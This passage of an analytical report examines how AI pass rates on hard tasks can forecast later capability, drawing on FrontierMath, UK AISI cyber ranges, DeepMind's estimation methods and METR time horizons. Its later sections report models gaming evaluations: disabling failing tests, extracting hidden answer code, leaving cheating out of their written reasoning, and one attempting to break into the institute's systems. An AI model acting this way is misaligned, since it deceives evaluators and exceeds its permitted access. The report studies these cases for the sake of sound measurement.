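The same is true of problems with no recorded success. As of GPT-5.4, 28 of the original 48 problems had not been solved by any model. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the corrected tier on 12 September 2026 or shortly before. Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's approach was close to his own. Epoch had once warned on its website that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades.

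Past successes therefore predicted well what the next model would solve, but not what would stay unsolved a few releases later. Forecasters can no longer test this difference on the corrected tier, because it has no unsolved problems left. One replacement is a set of 68 open problems, on which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports a score of 3% for GPT-6 Astra and zero for the four other models tested.

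## UK cyber ranges: from no successes to success in every run

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks without human help. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when something fails. A failed attack may still complete most of the steps, whereas an answer to a FrontierMath problem is either right or wrong. The institute's results therefore make it possible to check whether near misses give warning of later success when no attempt has yet succeeded.

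### Gradual progress on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

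Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had never finished that range.

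After the first three successes on The Last Ones, the pass-rate heuristic would have forecast that a later model would finish more than half the time, and the later version narrowly did. GPT-5.5's result doesn't count against the forecast, because GPT-5.5 came from another developer at about the same time and wasn't a successor to Mythos Preview. The heuristic gave no forecast from Opus 4.6's ten failures.

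Success rates rose similarly on the institute's shorter exercises, in which a model must break into a single system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Models later completed them occasionally, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was succeeding 73% of the time. This is an average over many exercises, so models may have gone from never completing some of them to always completing them, without a period of occasional success.

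### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts say little about a pass rate. The table gives the true rates that are compatible with each result, using 95% confidence intervals.

| Range | Model | Attempts finished | Compatible pass rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
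| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Three or more of ten attempts would succeed only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would succeed about as rarely if it were 65%. Opus 4.6 has only an upper bound, because a score of zero can't overestimate the true rate. At a true rate of 26%, all ten attempts would fail 5% of the time. These calculations assume independent attempts.

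The counts alone can't show that the later version of Mythos Preview is better at The Last Ones than the first. If the two versions had the same pass rate and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

Even the change on Cooling Tower from no successes to three could be chance. AISI doesn't report how many attempts the first version made there. If it made ten, as the later version did, three successes spread at random over the 20 attempts would all fall to the later version about 11% of the time. The improvement is probably real, because results improved on both ranges and AISI describes the later version's cyber results as stronger overall. But a forecaster can't tell from three successes in ten attempts whether the pass rate is 10% or 50%. Estimating a rate of 30% to within about ten percentage points would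 take some 80 attempts, and a single attempt on these ranges can use 100 million tokens.

### The jump on Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

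The Astra models have succeeded often enough to show that they are reliable on this range. If GPT-6 Astra's true pass rate were below 76%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. The equivalent bound for GPT-6.2 Astra is 78%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed news account of the test, does not report how many attempts Sol made or how far it got. Sol's true pass rate could have been as high as 22% if it made 12 attempts, like the Astra models, or 45% if it made five.

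Not knowing how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made hardly affects the comparison between the models. Even if it made only two, assigning two failures and 11 successes at random to the models' 13 attempts would give both failures to GPT-5.6 Sol just over 1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is therefore almost certainly better at this task, but it is unclear whether its predecessor was incapable of it or merely unreliable. The rare successes that the heuristic needs would have turned up with more attempts only if the predecessor was merely unreliable.

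The test conditions made Zero Energy easier than an attack on a real company:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking, were off.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials.

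Thesis9 adds that the network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

All of this limits what the result implies about real attacks. It matters less for the heuristic, which compares models on the same task. The accidental foothold could have distorted the comparison if only the Astra models had it, but Thesis9 describes it as a fault in the range's configuration and doesn't single out any model. But the foothold may well have raised the pass rates. The institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside, and the pass rate from outside could be well below 100%.

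### Why no successes need not mean a long wait

The simplest reason is that a small sample can miss a meaningful pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If the next generation multiplies the odds of success by 100, as in the earlier worked example, that 5% becomes 84%. An observer who made ten attempts with each model would probably see a jump from no successes to success in most runs, even though the pass rate rose as the heuristic describes.

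Pass rates on tasks with many steps can also jump in ways that forecasters could not have predicted from any practical number of attempts. As in the earlier 20-step example, the success rate on each step may rise steadily while the pass rate on the whole task stays close to zero for most of that time.

New tests also tend to start with zeros because evaluators design them to be too hard for current models, so a score of zero partly depends on when they built the test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute meant it to stay challenging for some time. But according to Thesis9, models solved it the first time the institute used it. Forecasters therefore seem to have had no chance to watch earlier models fail at it.

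Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a post on the day of the announcement, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute has more data on these abilities than almost anyone else and has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year.

A score of zero still doesn't mean that success is imminent. GPT-4o would presumably also have scored zero on Zero Energy in 2024, when success was more than two years away. The heuristic can't show whether success is one model generation away or five, so a forecaster needs some other measurement.

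### Whether partial progress gave better warning

On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed was an obvious measure of progress. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed half the steps, and a forecaster could have used this to estimate how close it was to finishing.

Suppose that a run ends at the first step the model fails, and that every step has the same probability q of success. The average number of steps completed and the probability of finishing are then

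average steps = q(1 − q^32) / (1 − q)

pass rate = q^32

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that q is about 95.3%, which gives a pass rate of 22%. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies that q is about 97.6%, which gives 46%. By this estimate, Opus 4.6 was already close to finishing occasionally and was slightly unlucky to fail all ten attempts, which had about a 9% chance of happening. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, fewer than estimated but well within the range of chance.

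The step counts were a more useful warning than the number of finished attacks. February's model failed all ten times, but the steps it completed gave reason to expect success soon, and April's model succeeded. The estimate is similar to the milestone methods that DeepMind has used in its capability tests, but cruder.

The assumptions behind it are clearly wrong in detail, though, because steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry a step until it runs out of tokens. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that the difficulty was uneven. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, and three of them completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only a little better than Opus 4.6's average. Much of the gain in the average came from the completed runs, as one would expect if there were an obstacle somewhere past the middle and the steps after it were fairly easy.

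The same average of 16 steps could also come from ten runs that all stopped at step 16. In that case the pass rate might be zero, and progress would depend on the model learning to do one thing it couldn't do. A forecaster would want to see where each run ended as well as the average.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of Cooling Tower that involve ordinary office computing, before reaching the industrial systems. AISI cautioned at the time that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version got past the obstacle and finished the range in three of ten attempts. The first version's low partial progress would have been a poor guide to its abilities, because it never reached later steps that it might have been able to do.

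For Zero Energy, the best available substitute for a step count is a separate set of tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for their developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on three kinds of short challenge. The older model already scored close to the maximum on two of them.

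| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Small gains on each step compound over a long task, so improvements of this size could turn an attack that rarely works into one that usually does. The averages don't prove this happened, since a model could average 85% by always solving most challenges and never solving the rest. The models hardly improved at avoiding detection, but no security team was watching Zero Energy, so that weakness probably didn't hinder them much.

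The component scores were a reasonable warning that GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the necessary skills, but they weren't strong enough to predict success in every run. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which would have misled a forecaster about hardened networks, since the same model beat Zero Energy every time. The two organisations evidently tested against different kinds of hardening, and the accidental foothold may account for some of the difference.

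OpenAI gave a more direct warning before it released GPT-6 Astra, announcing that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". The warning came when GPT-6 Astra already existed, so it was more a measurement than a forecast.

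### How token budgets move the pass rate

A model's pass rate can also rise without more training if evaluators let it work for longer. AISI's regular set of short cyber tasks includes six that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time but failed the sixth at least once. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

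AISI found that higher token limits also improve performance in software engineering. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two benchmarks by about 25%. The limit on The Last Ones is 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

Token budgets complicate comparisons between model generations because newer models make better use of them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with token limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore make two generations look nearly equal when the newer one would be far ahead with a larger budget. The researchers recommend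 comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range.

An "attempt" also means something different in the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. The model received feedback on whether it had completed the task and could continue until it succeeded or used up its tokens. One attempt contains many smaller tries, so its pass rate is closer to pass@k than to the pass rate on a single exam answer. This setup is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but its pass rates shouldn't be compared with those from tests that allow one answer.

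Whether progress looks sudden may depend on the time limit. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the institute had stopped every run after 40 hours and the models had worked in the same way, GPT-6 Astra would have finished at most 5 of 11 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra at least 6 of 12. The three models would then have finished none, fewer than half, and at least half of their runs, which looks much more like the gradual progress on The Last Ones.

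The institute says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, its pass rate of zero depended on the set-up as well as the model. Forecasters who see no successes can allow more time or tokens before concluding that a task is beyond current models. Any success would give them a pass rate above zero to use in the heuristic.

### Erdil's case for starting from task difficulty

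*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) more broadly criticizes economists' habit of extrapolating from AI's present abilities. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very poorly, he thinks forecasters should start from how hard the task is to automate. That depends on things like how much training data exists and how expensive it is to tell the model whether it succeeded.

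His main evidence is historical. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which had become central by 2025. Someone extrapolating from the abilities in the table would have missed them.

As an alternative, Erdil treats the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough for any task a human can do. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and about 10^24 by the age of 30. AI developers can already afford both, so they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between about 10^30 operations, the most that developers could have used so far, and 10^45, with each factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of those 15 factors of ten, which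 gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Zero Energy supports the negative half of his argument, because the record of failures didn't indicate what the next model would do. But his alternative would not have given a date either. The estimate from the brain is the same for every mental task, so it can't show whether a network will resist attack for three months or three years.

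His approach is more useful for ranking tasks. He expects AI to first master tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given humans especially efficient methods. Hacking fits both conditions, and a computer can usually check whether an attack worked, which makes reinforcement learning practical. A forecaster in 2025 could therefore reasonably have expected AI to master hacking before, say, boiler repair, whatever the pass rates were at the time.

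Difficulty in this sense is different from how hard a task looks to human experts. The institute relied partly on the second kind of difficulty when it wrongly forecast that Zero Energy would last. Experts had reviewed the design, and it followed many of the practices that stop human attackers.

Erdil also draws a sharper line between tasks models can and can't do than the cyber ranges do. Opus 4.6 could not complete The Last Ones, but it got halfway, and that partial progress was a better guide to the next few months than either its pass rate of zero or an estimate based on the brain. His argument is mainly about forecasts more than a few years ahead, for which today's near misses are less informative. For the next release or two, it still seems better to start from evidence of what current models can do, as long as that includes how far they get when they fail.

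## DeepMind's capability tests: estimating success rates too low to observe

The step-count estimate for The Last Ones was a rough version of a method that Google DeepMind had already used more carefully. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and self-proliferation, which includes a model acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. The models failed every attempt at some of these tasks. The heuristic starts from a pass rate, and a record of failures doesn't show whether the true rate is one in a hundred or one in a million.

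PassUntil measures very low success rates by making up to 100,000 attempts. This is practical when an attempt is a few lines of text but not when each one means running an AI agent for hours, so the DeepMind researchers looked for indirect estimates.

### Multiplying the parts of a task

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the methods. The milestone method divides a task into parts that the model must complete in order. Testers start the model at the beginning of each part, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it reaches the next milestone. They multiply these success rates to estimate the pass rate for the whole task.

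Suppose a task has four milestones and a model reaches each one from the previous one 10% of the time. Its pass rate on the whole task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If testers ran the model 100 times toward each milestone, they would see about ten successes for each, and their estimate of the pass rate would usually be within a factor of two of the truth. If the four parts of the task are equally long, these 400 partial runs take as much work as 100 full attempts. Getting the same precision by counting complete successes would take about 24,000 full attempts.

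The separate rates also help with forecasting, because they show whether the model is moderately weak at every milestone or stuck at one. Gains at every milestone compound, as in the earlier 20-step task. If the odds of passing each milestone rose a hundredfold, the pass rate on the whole task would rise from 0.01% to 71%.

If the model never reaches one of the milestones, the product is zero again. Phuong and colleagues therefore started by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the results and reported an upper limit. On the "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at all four milestones, and the upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below one in 2,700.

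That is a strong conclusion to draw from 40 failures, and much of it comes from the starting assumption. After ten failures, the average estimate of the model's chance of passing a single milestone is still 1 in 12, which makes the average for all four about 1 in 21,000. If the testers had divided the same task into eight milestones and the model had failed ten times at each, the average would have been 1 in 430 million. Failing at shorter, easier milestones does suggest a weaker model, but surely not one that is 20,000 times less likely to complete the task.

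A limit on the success rate for one attempt also doesn't show how likely a model is to succeed over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) used the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many tries a model could have while its chance of finishing stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a single milestone separately. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has reached, because it then no longer needs four successes in a row.

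Real agents can often keep some of their progress, as an attacker does after gaining access to one computer on a network, so the larger figure could be falsely reassuring. Even the smaller figure assumes that the model does no better in real use than it did from the starting points the testers prepared. That assumption could be wrong if the model learns from its mistakes or finds another route.

### Counting an expert's help

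DeepMind's other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where milestones don't give an estimate. Each time the model has to act, it generates several possible continuations, and the testers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model has received.

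The method measures this help in bits. Choosing the continuation in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated pass rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If a task takes three turns and the expert picks the first, first and third continuations, the estimated pass rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

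But the estimate halves with each turn even when the model needs no help. On a task with ten trivial turns, the expert would pick the first continuation every time, and the estimate would be 1 in 1,024 for a model that never fails. Højmark and colleagues point out that someone could keep adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until its bit count matched a hard task's. The two tasks would still have very different pass rates, so no formula can reliably convert bits into pass rates.

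A sound correction would divide the probability that the model writes the chosen continuation by the probability that the expert's procedure selects it. On a turn where almost any continuation would work, that ratio should be close to one.

### How the estimates compared with measured rates

To test both methods, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete, so they could measure the pass rates directly. The tasks had between two and eight milestones and included running Python code and solving logic puzzles. They made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 runs at each milestone. For the expert method, they made three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each turn.

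The table shows six of the ten tasks. The second column counts every attempt with a correct final answer, while the third counts only attempts that also got every milestone right in the intended order.

| Task | Correct final answer | All milestones correct, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modify and run a script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Deduce who gave no gift | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
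| Follow clues through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Write and reuse a number sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone method worked well when an attempt had to pass every milestone in order, as the method assumes. The measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the measured rate was above the interval.

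The estimates were too low because models often reached the right answer without completing every milestone. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks for their natural order, so the problem is probably worse on tasks without one. A programmer debugging a large codebase can fix the errors in many different orders. DeepMind also had trouble defining milestones for one of its tasks, writing a computer worm.

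On nine of the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was within a factor of about two of the rate for final answers, which is accurate enough for many forecasts. But testers don't need milestones for a task that a model completes half the time. Successes were rare only on the script task, where the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 3%. Three successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.6%, but even that is twice the method's upper limit of 0.3%.

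The starting point seems to explain much of this error. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone of the script task, all with poor work, and the runs at the second milestone had to build on that work. When the researchers started the second part from a human-written solution instead, the estimate for the whole task rose about fortyfold, to 4.3%.

The expert method did much worse. It gave the doubling task, which the model almost always completed, a lower estimate than the script task, which the model almost always failed. The researchers also tried a version in which the expert counts how many of the sampled continuations would make progress, giving a success rate for each turn. This raised the estimate for the doubling task to 98%, but it put the freon task at 24%, although the model got the final answer right 91% of the time.

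Both of DeepMind's methods underestimated the models' capabilities, which is a dangerous error in safety testing. A forecaster who used these estimates in the heuristic would also tend to predict success too late. Milestones are still useful for finding where a model gets stuck, but when there are other ways to complete the task, the estimate for the whole task is better treated as a rough lower bound.

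### Predicting many attempts from a few

When attempts take fewer resources, a forecaster can make a modest number of them on every task in a benchmark and extrapolate to thousands. The standard estimator of pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of attempts made, so researchers have often plotted the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extended a straight line through the values they can measure.

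If pass@10 is 20% and pass@100 is 40%, such a line predicts 80% at 1,000 attempts and 160% at 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues found that predictions above 100% were common in practice and identified several causes. The values of pass@k for different k come from the same attempts, so the points used to fit the line aren't independent. Some points are also much noisier than others, which an ordinary straight-line fit ignores.

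A more basic problem is that the early part of the curve may reflect different tasks from the later part. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1, where the first term comes from moderately hard tasks and the second from very hard ones. The unsolved share falls from 90% after one attempt to 16% after ten. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts that 0.5% will remain after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%, because almost all the tasks left by then are very hard.

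Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the pass rates, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. They then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution of pass rates p to predict pass@k. A task with no successes in ten attempts can have a pass rate of 5% or 0.01%, so they don't have to treat its rate as zero.

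The fitted spread of pass rates can matter more than their average. With α = 1 and β = 9, the average pass rate is 10% and the predicted pass@1000 is 99%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average is still 10%, but many more tasks have rates near zero, so the predicted pass@1000 is only 53%.

Hard tasks should get more of the attempts. A model will almost certainly solve a task within 1,000 attempts whether its pass rate is 25% or 75%, so measuring that rate precisely is of little use. The difference between 0.1% and 0.001% matters far more, because it changes the chance of success within 1,000 attempts from 63% to 1%. For a simpler estimator of success within k attempts, Kazdan and colleagues showed that the ideal number of test attempts at a task with pass rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This is largest when p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% for k = 1,000. Nobody knows p in advance, so in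 practice they take the tasks with the fewest successes so far and attempt whichever of them has had the fewest attempts.

They tested the method on competition mathematics, competitive programming and prompts meant to make models misbehave, using existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. From a small sample of these attempts, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000. On mathematics, their method had the smallest mean squared error for nearly every model, sample size and value of k, and for some models and benchmarks its error was less than a tenth that of the alternatives. An earlier method that also fitted a distribution tended to underestimate pass@k when k was large.

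They published these errors as charts and gave exact figures only for simulated tasks. With 256 attempts spread over 64 simulated tasks, the typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.4 percentage points when every task got the same number of attempts and 0.2 points when hard tasks got more. The older method's errors were 17 and 5 points respectively. This test favoured their method because the simulated pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which is a beta distribution. On the real benchmarks, they couldn't easily separate the benefit of giving hard tasks more attempts from the benefit of the better fit.

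The method also requires independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its earlier failures. Because the records contained 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers couldn't check the method's accuracy for pass rates below about one in 10,000.

The method predicts how the same model would perform with more attempts. If pass@100 is 20% and the predicted pass@10,000 is 60%, many of the unsolved tasks probably have small but positive pass rates. The heuristic applies to such tasks, but the prediction doesn't show how much a later model will improve on them. The fitted distribution also describes only how many tasks have low pass rates, not which ones.

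### When the checker accepts failures

Every estimate so far has counted any accepted attempt as a success. Suppose a model can't do a task at all, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts. Its apparent pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and its apparent pass@500 is above 99%. The faulty FrontierMath answer keys mostly caused the opposite error, by rejecting correct answers.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker accepts 90 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so fewer than half of the answers it accepts are correct.

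*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the expected share of false passes grows with the number of attempts a model needs before its first pass. The table applies the paper's formula to a checker that never rejects a correct answer.

| Observed pass rate | False share of passes, if the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | False share of passes, if it accepts 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
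| 2% | 49% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | – | 100% |

(The dash marks a rate lower than false passes alone would produce on average.) A checker that is good enough for ranking models can therefore be useless for finding rare successes. False passes also limit what users gain from more attempts. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Stroebl and colleagues found in 2024 that the best number of attempts is often small because unit tests accept some wrong programs.

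CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, documented several false passes in late 2025. In one of its security tests, GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, the model overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. The test checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the attempt passed.

On a set of 498 software repairs, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five by gaming the tests, for example by disabling the check that was failing. That is 1% of its attempts, the same rate as in the example above, but 100 attempts per task would produce false passes on 63% of the set only if every task had the same 1% chance of a false pass on each attempt. In the security tests, several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. If only 1% of tasks have a loophole, false passes can raise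 pass@100 by at most one percentage point, although they would badly mislead a forecaster who looked only at those tasks.

Cheating can distort a result much more than this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

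### Reading the successful attempts

The best protection against counting cheating as success is to read the successful attempts. This takes little time when successes are rare, because a model that passes three times in 1,000 attempts leaves only three transcripts to read. If two turn out to be cheating, the estimate falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. Spot-checking a random sample of the 1,000 attempts would probably miss all three, and CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating.

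For larger numbers of attempts, CAISI uses AI reviewers to flag suspicious ones and people to confirm them. The AI reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to compare with what the model had done. Starting with reviewers that flagged too much also helped, since people could discard the false alarms.

But AI reviewers can't fully replace people. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts and AI judges both re-examined accepted answers, and the AI judges underestimated how many were wrong. For mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a stricter version of pass@k that counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. An audit of that measure, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), found that requiring an AI judge to approve the reasoning lowered scores by an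 average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models but only 4.1 for a newer one. The audit concluded that the measure now adds almost nothing to ordinary pass@k.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well either. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, and the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. On one task that a set-up error made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. If it had found the answer there, a forecaster would have seen a rare success on a task with a true pass rate of zero.

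AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge none of them includes an undetected cheat. It expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. Undetected cheating could make the heuristic appear accurate if a later model passes more often because it has become better at exploiting the checker.

If testers count cheating as failure, they may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, but discarding the cheating attempts can be worse. Suppose a model cheats in 90 of 100 attempts, succeeds honestly in two and fails in eight. Its pass rate is 2% if cheating counts as failure and 20% if the testers discard the 90. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, and its estimate of the model's time horizon became 71 hours, with a confidence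 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

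## METR time horizons: how long reliability takes

The cases so far help show whether rare successes become common, but they give little indication of how long that takes. METR's time horizons can help estimate this, because they measure how fast AI models progress to longer tasks. If success rates fall predictably as tasks get longer, and the length of task that models can handle doubles at a steady pace, a forecaster can estimate how many months a given rise in the success rate will take.

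### How METR fits the curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure a task's length, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task, typically six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

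log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the success rate, t is the task's length in human working time, and a and b are constants for the model. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the model itself is typically several times faster.

The formula is the Rasch model again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. Each time the length doubles, the odds of success are divided by the same factor. If that factor is 2 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

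Task length predicts difficulty better in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, the relationship is close to METR's. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

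### Horizons and doubling times

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

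METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Models released | Older suite (170 tasks) | Newer suite (228 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure uses results from the older suite for the earliest models. Progress seems to have sped up, though the choice of tasks clearly affects the estimates. Four months is a reasonable round number for the doubling time in forecasts, since it is close to the 131-day estimate for the period since 2023 and between the slower and faster estimates.

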